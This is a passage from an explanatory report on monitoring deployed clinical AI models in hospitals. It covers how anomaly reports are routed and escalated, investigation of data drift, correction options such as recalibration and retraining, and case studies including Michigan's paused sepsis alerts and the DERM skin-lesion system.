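Parts of the combined proposal look optimistic. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a judge from a different model family, partly because models can favour their own writing. But Pakull and colleagues found that all their judges favoured model-written text, some more strongly than the model that had written it. The proposal would also let automated checks clear low-risk texts and send the rest to clinicians. The omission check described above would miss 114 of the 180 incomplete notes, so experts would also need to read a random sample of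 the notes it clears.

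## Sending each report to the right engineers and clinicians

After a monitoring alarm, the technical owner has to find out what changed, and the clinical owner has to decide what nurses and doctors should do until then, so the routing rules have to alert both at once.

IHI gives a real example of two groups judging the same model differently. A data science team found that a model for predicting heart failure readmission had an AUROC above the usual standard. The oversight committee then asked how often flagged patients were readmitted, and found that most were not. IHI warns that if only one or two of every ten flagged patients are readmitted, care teams will quickly learn to ignore the alerts.

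### A new laboratory analyser

One Monday, the laboratory at the invented hospital switches to a new analyser whose lactate readings are 25% higher than the old one's. A blood sample that would have given 16 mg/dL now gives 20. The codes and units are the same, so checks on them don't detect the change. The patients are no sicker, but the deterioration model now flags 16% of them instead of 10%, or about 31 a week instead of 19.

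Assume that one in 20 of the extra flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment. If the problem lasted a year, the model's figures would change as follows:

| | Old analyser | New analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Flagged patients who would deteriorate | 300 | 330 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 21% |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 85% |

The model would catch 30 more deteriorations but produce 570 more false positives.

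If only the technical owner receives the report, the repair may be quick. The engineer plots each input, sees that lactate jumped on Monday morning, and learns from the laboratory that a new analyser went into service that day. The engineer then multiplies the incoming results by 0.8, which brings the flagged share back to 10%, and closes the report.

But doctors also read lactate results directly in the health record, and some may be giving fluids or antibiotics because of readings that are too high. Correcting the model's copy of the data doesn't help those patients. Or the old analyser may have been the inaccurate one. In that case, doctors now have better results and only the model needs a correction. The laboratory can find out which analyser is wrong by testing samples of known concentration, but an engineer focused on the model may not think to ask. Nurses may also have started to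 dismiss the clinical alerts, and nobody tells them the model is working normally again.

If only the clinical owner receives the report, they may review ten recent cases, find that most of the patients are well, and mistakenly conclude that the model has become too sensitive. Raising the threshold until the model flags 10% again would make the weekly count look normal, but the model would not flag the same patients as before. Patients with no recent lactate result would have the same scores as before but face a higher threshold, so some who need an alert would no longer get one.

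Sending the report to both owners could prevent all these mistakes, but it can also delay the response. The engineer may assume that the clinician is checking whether patients are sicker, while the clinician assumes that the engineer is checking the data. Both assumptions are reasonable, because each owner leaves a question to the person better able to answer it. If they wait three weeks for each other, nurses will receive about 35 extra clinical alerts in that time.

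### Evidence that a second recipient can reduce follow-up

Nobody appears to have tested methods for routing reports about AI models. El Arab and colleagues found very little interventional evidence on monitoring systems and response pathways. The best available evidence comes from messages about patients' test results, but a test result concerns one patient and usually has an obvious next step, while an anomaly may affect hundreds of patients and have an unknown cause.

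Hardeep Singh, a patient safety researcher at the Houston VA, and colleagues followed about 1,200 electronic notifications of abnormal imaging results. According to HealthDay, clinicians left 18.1% of them unopened for two weeks. The odds of this were about twice as high when the notification went to more than one clinician. The study was observational, so notifications sent to more than one clinician may have differed in other ways. For example, some may have concerned patients whose care was already split between clinics.

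The rapid review *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* describes a study in which notifying two clinicians reduced follow-up because each believed the other would act. Follow-up improved when the radiologist also spoke to the clinician. This study may be the same research by Singh's team, so the two accounts shouldn't count as independent findings.

Sending a report to a second person could make it more likely to be ignored. Suppose a person who receives reports alone ignores 20% of them. If two recipients each ignored 20% independently, both would ignore only 4% of the reports. But if each relied on the other and ignored half, still independently, both would ignore 25%.

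The solution is to give the two owners different tasks, but the hospital then needs both of them to respond. If each completes their task 80% of the time, both tasks get done only 64% of the time. Adding an equally reliable deputy for each owner raises this to 92%, provided that someone notices when an owner hasn't responded.

### Classifying the anomaly and grading its urgency

At first, the hospital can classify an anomaly only by what the monitoring system has measured. Missing runs or inputs suggest a technical fault, so the technical owner should investigate first. A rise in overrides on one ward suggests a change in use, so the clinical owner should investigate first. A change in the share of flagged patients could have either cause, so both owners should investigate.

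*Ethical considerations in design and implementation of home-based smart care for dementia* describes a similar approach in a system that monitors people with dementia at home. Its dashboard ranks messages by potential seriousness and separates technical, clinical and environmental ones so that each reaches the right team. These messages concern patients and their homes, so the system is useful here only as a design example.

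A report's class should determine who investigates first, but it shouldn't stop others from receiving the report. In the analyser case, an engineer could class the rise in lactate as data drift and a clinician could class it as an increase in severe illness. Under either class, the laboratory would not have received the report.

The urgency grade sets the deadline for a reply. Like the alarm threshold, it should reflect the possible harm, as well as how many patients the fault could reach before the next working day. The invented hospital might use three grades:

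| Grade | Example | Reply due | First message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | The deterioration model stops running at night | Within 60 minutes, at any hour | Page or phone call |
| Prompt | The flagged share rises from 10% to 16% | The same working day | Secure message |
| Routine | An input with little influence on the score drifts slowly | At the weekly meeting | Weekly summary |

These deadlines are illustrative, but hospitals already vary deadlines by urgency for other messages. *Adherence to National Guidelines for Timeliness of Test Results Communication to Patients* (Meyer, Scott and Singh, 2022) explains that the VA requires clinicians to tell patients about abnormal results within seven days if the patient needs to act and within 14 days otherwise. Catholic Health's *Critical Values Policy* (2023) gives staff 60 minutes to reply to a secure text about a patient's care. If no reply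 comes by then, the sender must immediately try another means of contact.

An owner should be able to change the grade. The analyser case starts as prompt because the extra clinical alerts are mostly a nuisance. It becomes urgent once the engineer finds that the lactate readings themselves have changed, because doctors could be treating patients based on wrong results.

### Naming the owners

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight has to be assigned explicitly, especially when several people share it. It distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-generated report, from systemic oversight, such as a developer looking for drift across many cases. A third layer covers compliance with regulations and contracts. In the analyser case, a nurse can judge one patient's clinical alert but can't see that lactate has shifted across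 the hospital. An engineer can detect that shift without being able to see the patient.

IHI reports that some organisations share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional who looks after the infrastructure. The IT role is useful because a data scientist who finds a broken feed may not be able to repair it. The analyser case also needs a fourth person, a contact in the laboratory. A hospital could list such a contact for every system that supplies data to the model.

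With that many people involved, one of them should coordinate the response and be the only person who can close the report. The technical owner could do this for changes in inputs and the clinical owner for changes in use. The coordinator can leave work to the others but has to check that they have finished it.

*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends a monitoring plan, written before launch, that lists the responsible people, the escalation routes and the criteria for returning to an earlier version of the model or retiring it. Otherwise, staff have to find out who owns the model while a fault is affecting patients.

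### What each report should contain

Engineers and clinicians need different facts about the same anomaly. By the time the engineer has traced the change to lactate, the two versions of the analyser report might contain the following:

| | Technical owner | Clinical owner |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Median lactate rose from 14 to 17.5 mg/dL, with other inputs stable | The model flags about 31 patients a week instead of 19 |
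| Time of onset | Monday, 06:40 | Monday morning |
| Version | Model 2.1, unchanged since January | No change to the model |
| Comparison | The previous four weeks and the same month last year | Typical numbers for each ward |
| Affected cases | Identifiers of the logged runs | Names and wards of current inpatients whose clinical alert may depend on the shift |
| Likely error | Scores too high when the lactate result is recent | More false positives, and lactate results that may be too high |
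| What to do meanwhile | Keep the logs and don't retrain | Keep responding to clinical alerts, and call the laboratory before treating on lactate alone |
| Task | Find the source of the shift by noon | Review ten newly flagged patients and message the wards by noon |

Both versions should show both tasks and the coordinator's name, so that neither owner has to guess what the other is doing.

To list the affected patients, an engineer can rerun each prediction in the log with lactate multiplied by 0.8 and see which patients would fall below the threshold. In a typical week, that would be about 12 of the 31. Nurses still shouldn't ignore those 12, because one in 20 of them would deteriorate without treatment, or roughly one patient every two weeks.

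Sometimes the direction of the error is still unknown when the hospital sends the first report. Writing "unknown" and following up is better than holding the report until the engineer has finished. The first message should also include the main facts. *Improving Critical Value Notification through Secure Text Messaging* (2020) describes a hospital that used to page clinicians about dangerous laboratory results and wait for them to call back for the value. The hospital began sending the value directly to their phones so that they could act sooner.

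If the anomaly may have affected care, the hospital's patient safety team should also receive a report. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) notes that guidance from the Coalition for Health AI and The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counts performance degradation and near misses as patient safety events. Under that definition, the analyser case could qualify even if no patient was harmed.

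### Acknowledgement and escalation

A read receipt shows only that someone opened a message. In Singh's study, 7.7% of the notifications had not led to timely follow-up after four weeks, and the rate was similar whether or not the clinician had opened them. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which examined investigations of delayed diagnoses in the VA, describes a clinician who received a note asking for a correction to an order and signed off the note without making the correction.

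An acknowledgement should therefore include what the person will do and by when. Similarly, laboratories that phone in life-threatening results must record whom they called and when, and ask the clinician to repeat the information back, according to Clinical Laboratory News. For an anomaly report, the technical owner might reply, "I'll compare the lactate data with the laboratory's change log by noon." The coordinator then tracks two deadlines, one for the reply and one for the work.

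If the report's owner doesn't reply, the hospital should try another channel before contacting someone else, since an owner who missed a secure message may answer the phone. If that fails too, the report goes to the deputy, then to the head of the department. Catholic Health also requires senders to stop texting and speak to the recipient if two text exchanges haven't settled a question.

Singh's team phoned clinicians about the 92 notifications that still lacked follow-up after four weeks. AuntMinnie's *Some critical alerts for imaging tests are ignored, study shows* reports that half of those cases had follow-up within seven days of the call. The study had no comparison group, so some might have had follow-up anyway, but the calls probably helped, since these cases had already gone four weeks without it. The other half still had none after a week, so a single call isn't enough. The delays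 mattered because 26 of the 92 notifications led to new diagnoses, including 11 cancers.

A report may also go unanswered simply because its recipient is away. In the VA investigations, some biopsy results had gone to a clinician on maternity leave with nobody covering. Clinicians surveyed for *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* rated a standard procedure for handling results when the ordering clinician is away as the most helpful proposal, followed by electronic confirmation that someone had reviewed the result. A hospital can deal with absence by addressing each report to a role, such as "technical owner on call", and using a rota to assign a named person to that role each day.

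Improvements in follow-up can also fade. Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*, studied the VA's move to team-based primary care. For most of the cancer-related tests they examined, the change was associated only in the short term with fewer potentially missed follow-ups. A routing system that worked at launch may no longer work two years later, so a hospital could send a test report one night each quarter and time the replies.

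### Too many reports

Escalation rules increase the number of messages, and people who receive too many start to miss the important ones. One clinician in the VA investigations received more than 100 notifications a day and missed test results. Another, covering for a colleague, received more than 200 in one day and missed an abnormal result. In focus groups with 44 VA staff, described in *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, primary care providers considered many of their notifications unnecessary.

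Few hospitals would produce 100 anomaly reports a day, but the clinical owner may be one of those clinicians, and would receive the reports on top of everything else. A single fault can also set off several checks. The new analyser could trigger three alarms for the deterioration model (lactate values, average scores and the share of patients flagged) and the same three for a sepsis model that uses lactate. If each of the six alarms goes to two owners and two deputies, the hospital sends 24 messages about one change in the laboratory.

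Software could combine monitoring alarms that start at about the same time and involve the same input. The owners would then get one report listing all six, and deputies would be notified only if an owner didn't reply. Grouping can hide a second fault that starts on the same day, so the coordinator should check that all six measures return to normal after the repair.

### Stanford's framework

Stanford Health Care decides in advance what staff will do when a measure changes. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe a framework with three parts:

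- Integrity monitoring covers whether the system is running, whether it produces errors, and whether changes in surrounding IT systems have disrupted it.
- Performance monitoring covers whether its results remain accurate as care and input data change.
- Impact monitoring covers whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

Each system's monitoring plan specifies which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act if they change, and what that person should do. This framework applies to both risk models and language models.

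Shah and colleagues report how Stanford applies the three parts to the automations in ChatEHR. For integrity, software logs the number of records processed, response times and errors for every automation. Few errors occurred across more than 7,500 jobs. The team also periodically re-extracts some test patients' records and compares them with the original copies, which can reveal a retrieval fault or a change in documentation. This comparison wouldn't catch a new analyser, because the test patients' old lactate results would stay the same.

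Performance and impact measures depend on the task:

| Automation | Performance | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Finds patients who may be suitable for hospice care | 81% of clinicians' feedback was positive | 20% of the patients whom clinicians confirmed went on to a hospice referral |
| Finds surgical patients who may need medical co-management | 77.9% of feedback was positive | The service saw 50% of confirmed patients |
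| Looks for surgical site infections | Target: reviewers confirm 10% of flagged cases | Mainly assessed through users' comments where later actions are hard to track |
| Finds patients who could move to a lower-acuity unit | No figure, because it launched before Stanford consistently collected feedback | Saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day |

A confirmation rate of 10% would be alarming for the hospice automation, but it is the target for the infection automation. The infection automation is meant to miss as few infections as possible and leave reviewers to reject the false positives. An engineer who didn't know this could report a fault that doesn't exist, so the clinical owner needs to help set the expected value for each metric.

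Measuring performance and impact separately also helps route reports. If hospice referrals fell from 20% to 5% of confirmed patients while clinicians' feedback stayed at 81% positive, the automation would probably be working as before. The clinical owner would then look for a cause in patient care, such as a shortage of hospice places.

For the invented deterioration model, a plan in Stanford's format might look like this:

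| | Metric | Review | Responsible person | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Completed hourly runs and age of the latest lactate results | Daily | Technical owner | Restore the feed and tell the wards which scores are unreliable |
| Performance | Observed deteriorations compared with predicted ones, for flagged and unflagged patients separately | First Monday of each month | Technical owner, with the clinical owner reading cases | Open an investigation |
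| Impact | Share of flagged patients whom a doctor sees within an hour | Each quarter | Clinical owner | Review staffing and whether the model is still worth using |

The analyser case shows a gap in this plan. The daily check finds nothing because the lactate results are recent and the model runs every hour, and the monthly review could be four weeks away. Adding the flagged share and the distribution of each important input to the weekly checks would close this gap.

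Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring takes time and money that some health systems lack, and that parts of a large organisation may disagree about what counts as success. Stanford has unusual advantages. Its data scientists work inside the IT department, so they can go directly to the people who maintain the record system. Senior executives also sit on the AI committees, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). A smaller hospital could use the same four columns with fewer metrics.

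### How Vanderbilt designed VAMOS

Vanderbilt University Medical Center asked future users of its AI monitoring system what they needed to see. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of this system, the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS). Clinicians, health system leaders and technical experts took part in nine design sessions to create early prototypes. The team built a working version, interviewed eight people about it and revised it. Reviewers from several disciplines then looked for remaining usability problems.

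The users needed different levels of detail, so the design has a dashboard covering all the models, expandable summaries, and a page for each model. A leader can look for models with problems across the organisation, and an engineer can open one model and examine its metrics.

*Creating an AI-Enabled, Academic Learning Health System* (Embí, 2025) lists nine design considerations from this work. Several directly concern routing. Users should be able to find out how critical a model is and whom to contact about it. For each model, the system should collect user feedback and keep notes and action items. It should also produce reports for different audiences and help technical, operational and clinical teams communicate. The others cover the range of users and models, the analysis of performance and drift, and flexible displays of change over time.

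A mock-up of the dashboard gives each model a row, with columns for performance, process, outcomes and fairness. If any of these turns red, the software sends a message to the model's contacts. The row for Cornelius, Vanderbilt's readmission model, has an example notice that the model is firing more often. The analyser fault would first appear in the same way. Other notices warn of upcoming reviews, planned downtime and software upgrades, and could prevent some investigations. For example, if the laboratory had announced its new analyser on the dashboard, the technical owner could have compared it with the old one before the switch.

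The design work tested whether people could use VAMOS, but not whether it leads hospitals to fix faults sooner. Its initial users were Vanderbilt's AI governance committee and health IT department, so ward staff may still need someone to pass instructions on to them. Embí and his colleagues have since made the platform open source and formed a group of early adopters. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* lists UCSF, Oregon Health & Science University and Mass General Brigham among the health systems involved. The group is working on common metrics and has brought in HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data.

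Embí hopes that hospitals will eventually be able to warn each other. A hospital with many Hispanic patients might be the first to notice that a model performs poorly for them, and others using the model could then check their own results. Hospitals could also warn each other about changes in laboratory equipment. If another hospital had already installed the new analyser and recorded a 25% rise in lactate, the invented hospital could have corrected the model's input on the first day. Such warnings would require hospitals to share details of their equipment as well as the model's results.

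## Finding the cause and correcting the model

Guan and colleagues compare correcting a model without knowing the cause of its decline to treating a patient without a diagnosis.

Suppose the invented deterioration model has flagged an average of 13 patients a week for four weeks, down from the usual 19. Nobody knows it yet, but three wards have started using a new electronic form for vital signs. When a nurse leaves the breathing rate blank, the form fills in a normal rate of 16 breaths a minute, so the model gives low scores to some patients who are struggling to breathe.

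### The order of investigation

The technical and clinical owners could work through five steps:

| Step | What they find | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the anomaly by recounting from the log | 52 flagged patients in four weeks instead of 76, too large a drop to blame on chance | Engineering |
| Check the data feed and software version | Same version, but many more breathing rates of exactly 16 | Engineering |
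| Compare sites and patient groups | Three wards fell from 36 flagged patients to 12, and the others stayed at 40 | Engineering, plus clinicians who know how the wards differ |
| Review sampled cases | Notes describe breathless patients whose recorded rate is 16 | Clinical |
| Decide whether affected patients need follow-up | 24 patients probably missed a clinical alert | Clinical, using a list from the engineer |

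The quick checks come first because they can make the slow ones unnecessary. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes a similar order for research: changes in the source data, performance, calibration, and finally the effect on clinical decisions.

In the second step, the engineer can rerun inputs saved before the drop. If they produce the same scores as before, the model's software hasn't changed and the new data are the most likely cause. Kopanitsa used missing and late inputs as signs that a change in workflow had caused drift. Counting missing values would mislead the engineer here, because the new form never leaves a breathing rate blank, which makes the data look more complete. The engineer has to plot the breathing rates to see the spike at 16.

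When the cause isn't obvious, Feng and colleagues suggest a cause-and-effect diagram, a standard tool in hospital quality improvement. The drop in performance goes at one end and possible causes go on branches, such as one for all measurements from the same device. The owners can start with the inputs that most influence the score. They should also compare performance across machines, since *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports large differences between them.

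Some causes never appear in the data feed. Guan and colleagues describe a pneumonia risk model that performed worse at a new hospital. Researchers linked the drop to a different policy on admitting patients to intensive care, which a clinician might know about without looking at any data.

To find the affected patients, the engineer reruns the four weeks with the suspicious values marked as missing. If the 24 extra patients resemble others the model flags, about seven of them would deteriorate without treatment. The clinical owner should first have someone see those still in hospital, then check the records of the rest for anyone who needs a call or an appointment. Other uses of the scores may need correcting too. At the Veterans Health Administration, Kolla and colleagues found that drift had also shifted a measure of palliative care quality that relied on the model's risk scores.

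Protecting patients shouldn't wait until the investigation is finished. As soon as the drop is confirmed, the clinical owner can tell nurses not to assume a patient is well just because there has been no clinical alert.

### Choosing a correction

| Correction | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the input | The model is sound but receives wrong or altered data | Staff forget the patients it has already scored |
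| Change the threshold | The ranking is good, but staff get too many or too few clinical alerts | The underlying fault stays hidden |
| Recalibrate | The ranking is good, but the risks are too high or too low | The outcomes used for the correction are wrong |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed for good | The new version is worse for some patients |
| Return to an earlier version | The problem began with an update | Old faults come back |
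| Restrict use | The model fails for one site or an identifiable group | Staff don't know which patients it excludes |
| Suspend | Patients could be harmed and no repair is ready | Correct clinical alerts stop too |
| Retire | Nobody needs the model, or no correction is good enough | Staff still depend on it |

The right correction for the invented model is to remove the form's default value. Retraining on the faulty data would lead the model to treat a breathing rate of 16 as weak evidence about a patient's risk, making its scores worse on wards where nurses had actually measured the rate.

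*Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly lost accuracy when the data management software changed, because the new software recorded identical measurements differently. Researchers fixed this by modifying the input so that the model worked with both systems. Sometimes the repair is a change in how staff work. The specificity of one melanoma detector differed by up to 40% depending on whether doctors had marked the skin with surgical ink, so photographing the lesion before marking it may help more than any change to the software.

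A threshold may need changing even when the model and its data are sound. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. When researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without affecting care, the data differed enough from the earlier set that they had to reset the threshold.

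Hospitals may also retire a model because it is no longer useful. UW Health in Wisconsin used one to predict busy days in an emergency department and decide when to call in an extra doctor. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) explain in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* that patient numbers rose and the hospital increased its daily staffing, so it no longer needed the prediction. UW Health calls only cases like this "retirement" and counts removals for errors separately. Without that distinction, readers of a list of retired models couldn't tell how many had failed.

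A hospital may not be able to make every correction itself. Feng and colleagues expect hospitals to make local adjustments and suppliers to make larger updates that need data from many sites. Some updates also need a regulator's approval. But a hospital can always stop using a model. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that hospitals keep their own record of the deployed version. A hospital would need this record to ask a supplier for the previous version.

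### A worked recalibration

Suppose the hospital starts giving all its inpatients a treatment that halves their odds of deterioration. The model doesn't account for the treatment, so its predicted risks are now too high. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the model gives only three scores and responses to clinical alerts haven't changed the outcomes.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected deteriorations | Observed | Corrected risk | Expected after correction |
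|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 90 | 45 | 0.5% | 45 |
| 20% | 600 | 120 | 67 | 11.1% | 67 |
| 45% | 400 | 180 | 116 | 29.0% | 116 |
| Total | 10,000 | 390 | 228 | | 228 |

The engineer looks for a number c that, when multiplied by every patient's odds, makes the expected total equal the observed one. As in the cumulative sum chart, a predicted risk p becomes:

corrected risk = cp / (1 − p + cp)

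The expected total is 264 with c = 0.6, 189 with c = 0.4, and 228 with c = 0.5, which matches the observed total. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the corrected risk is 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 11.1%.

Multiplying every risk by 228 / 390 would also give the right total. But it would predict 53 deteriorations in the lowest group instead of 45, and 105 in the highest instead of 116.

One multiplier isn't always enough. If a model's high predictions are too high and its low ones too low, the engineer can use Platt scaling, which fits two numbers:

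new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

In the example, a is ln(0.5), or −0.69, and b is 1. A value of b between 0 and 1 makes predictions less extreme. Feng and colleagues note that simple updates like this often work well in medicine, where data accumulate slowly, because a more complex update can fit the noise in a small sample.

Recalibration changes which patients trigger a clinical alert. If the threshold stays at 15%, the 600 patients who used to score 20% now fall below it. The model flags 400 patients instead of 1,000 and catches 116 of the 228 deteriorations (51%) instead of 183 (80%). Lowering the threshold to about 8% would flag the same 1,000 patients as before. Clinicians have to decide whether catching 67 more deteriorations is worth checking 600 more patients.

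The correction also needs enough reliable outcomes. One month would have about 19 deteriorations, so chance alone could make the observed total almost 50% too high or too low. Recalibrating to a count that misses some outcomes would make every predicted risk too low. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, for example, compares observed with expected readmissions for a model at Vanderbilt, but warns that patients may have been readmitted elsewhere.

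### How retraining can go wrong

Retraining is the most flexible correction, but also the easiest to get wrong. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats it as an option after a root-cause investigation rather than an automatic response to every shift.

One danger of retraining is bad labels. Finlayson and colleagues cite research showing that after the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. A model retrained on those codes would partly learn how hospitals bill. Labels can also be misleading when clinicians have successfully treated the patients the old model flagged.

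A retrained model may also lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The risk is greatest when engineers retrain on only recent data, and Guan and colleagues warn that performance can drop for rare conditions and small patient groups. Suppose 20 of the 390 patients who would deteriorate are on dialysis. The old version catches 15 of these 20 and 285 of the other 370, while the new version catches eight and 300. Overall sensitivity rises from 77% to 79%, so a hospital that looked only at the total would approve a version that misses most of the dialysis patients. Mixing older cases into the training data can help, but the hospital still has to compare the two versions group by group.

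Even a better model can cause mistakes if clinicians don't expect it to behave differently. Suppose the old version gave patients with chronic lung disease scores that were too high, and nurses learned to discount the resulting alerts. The new version corrects the scores, but the nurses go on discounting the alerts, which are now usually right. Before the switch, the hospital could run both versions on the same patients, ask clinicians to review the cases where the versions disagree, and tell the wards what will change.

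Returning to the earlier version can cause the same problem in reverse if clinicians have got used to the new one. The old version may also fail to recognise laboratory codes or devices introduced since.

### Michigan's suspension of its sepsis model

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off clinical alerts from a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, which supplies its record software. The model scores patients from 0 to 100 on their chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, and the hospital sent an alert at a score of 6. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had noticed alerts rising to levels that "felt untenable".

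*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's clinical AI governing committee made the decision. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the letter, led the committee. The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

The letter attributes the extra alerts to data that no longer matched the model's training. COVID-19 causes fever, so fever had become a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis. This explanation is plausible, but the later research doesn't establish it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems but didn't measure whether the alerts were correct. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose from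 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634.

The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, which removed many healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients, false positives, or both.

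The committee could act before settling this. Nurses had limited time, and Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts might have led to unsuitable care, because many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

Neither the letter nor Wong and colleagues' study reports whether Michigan restarted the alerts. A return to normal patient numbers would have been a poor reason to restart them, because the model performed poorly even before the pandemic. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an evaluation using data from 2018 and 2019, in which the model's AUROC was only 0.63 and 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis.

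### Surveillance of a skin-lesion system

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports on DERM, a system used at NHS hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk to analyse close-up photographs of suspicious skin lesions. If DERM classifies all of a patient's lesions as benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway. A consultant dermatologist reviewed each such case within 48 hours and could overturn the discharge, sending the patient to a hospital dermatologist.

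The company that makes DERM, Skin Analytics, replaced version A with version B in April 2022:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases DERM marked for discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges the second reader overturned | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
| Skin cancers found among those | 12 | 0 |
| Benign lesions correctly cleared, Birmingham and West Suffolk | 49.4%, 40.7% | 73.4%, 70.1% |
| Cancers and precancerous lesions referred, Birmingham and West Suffolk | 93.4%, 94.9% | 87.4%, 89.5% |

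Version B cleared many more benign lesions and missed no recorded cancers. But it referred a smaller share of the lesions that needed referral, because it classified more precancerous ones as benign. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this trade-off, and a hospital has to decide whether to accept it.

For each missed cancer, a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert reviewed the images, clinical details and laboratory report to decide whether the lesion should have been excluded, whether it looked unusual, or whether the AI had performed badly. Version A labelled three rare cancers benign. Two were melanomas beneath the skin with no visible change on the surface, which the panel judged unsuitable for the service. For those two, better patient screening would help more than retraining. A routine audit also found that staff had taken a few photographs with an unapproved lens, a fault that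 retraining wouldn't fix.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports removing the second reading for low-risk lesions. Second readers sent about 110 patients to hospital dermatologists for every cancer they caught. But the argument for removal depends heavily on the zero for version B, and Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary with the same title, doubt that the data were complete. They suspect that many later patients were still waiting for biopsies. When version B arrived, recorded skin cancers fell from 15.9% to 8.0% of cases in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk.

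Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) reply in *Response* that they never counted those patients as benign. But they accept that missing results could have biased the accuracy figures for version B and that more missed cancers might emerge. They add that a later report on about 30,000 lesions showed DERM still exceeding its sensitivity targets.

At version A's rate, second readers would have found about 14 cancers among version B's discharges, so chance can't explain why they found none. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the missing results make its size uncertain. Several of the researchers work for Skin Analytics, and the second readers also worked with the company. It would be fairer to run both versions on the same saved photographs and wait until every patient has a result.

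### Who can stop and restart a model

Hospitals need to plan their response before a fault occurs. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates the decisions to override the system immediately, suspend it across a unit, and declare it safe to use again. The article reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient safety organisation ECRI, and suggests drills to test the plan.

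At the invented hospital, any nurse or doctor could disregard a clinical alert about their own patient. The nurse in charge could suspend the model on one ward but would have to tell both owners immediately. Either owner, or the deputy on call, could suspend it everywhere if a measure crossed the action threshold or they found a dangerous fault. Both owners would have to approve a restart, because one has to confirm the repair and the other has to judge whether the wards can rely on the model. After serious harm, the AI committee would decide whether to restart it.

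Making suspension easier than restarting is sensible when a fault could hurt people quickly, but suspension can also harm patients. If clinical alerts normally prevent 150 deteriorations a year, each week without them could lead to about three more. The hospital therefore needs to know what care will replace the model before switching it off.

For the deterioration model, nurses could check vital signs more often and calculate a simple warning score by hand. The replacement shouldn't share the model's fault, as a hand-calculated score would if nurses took the breathing rate from the new form. Before AI, sepsis warnings used simple rules based partly on temperature and pulse, so many COVID-19 patients would have triggered those too.

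The skin-cancer service already routinely sends some patients straight to hospital dermatologists without an AI assessment. Staff did this for 3,575 lesions, for reasons such as size, open wounds, hair or poor image quality. If DERM were suspended, its other patients could follow the same route, provided there were enough dermatologists. In Birmingham, version B and the second readers together discharged 898 patients in about six months, so a suspension would add more than 30 cases a week to the hospital's workload.

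*High Time for Pathology AI* calls for a new validation before a model is reactivated if a change warrants it. The evidence needed for a restart depends on what caused the problem. After the faulty form is fixed, the engineer can rerun the affected cases, confirm that new breathing rates look normal, and run the model silently for a few days while clinicians review the cases it flags. The model hasn't changed, so its earlier validation still applies.

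Testing a retrained model requires evidence about outcomes, which takes much longer to collect. Suppose the model's actual positive predictive value is 30% and the hospital wants to show that it is above 25%. For an 80% chance of showing this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the hospital would need about 480 flagged patients, or 25 weeks of silent running. At three preventable deteriorations a week, waiting that long could do more harm than using a slightly weaker model. The hospital could instead test the retrained model on saved cases excluded from its training data, then restart it on one or two wards with extra checks.

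## Who is accountable when a warning is missed or ignored

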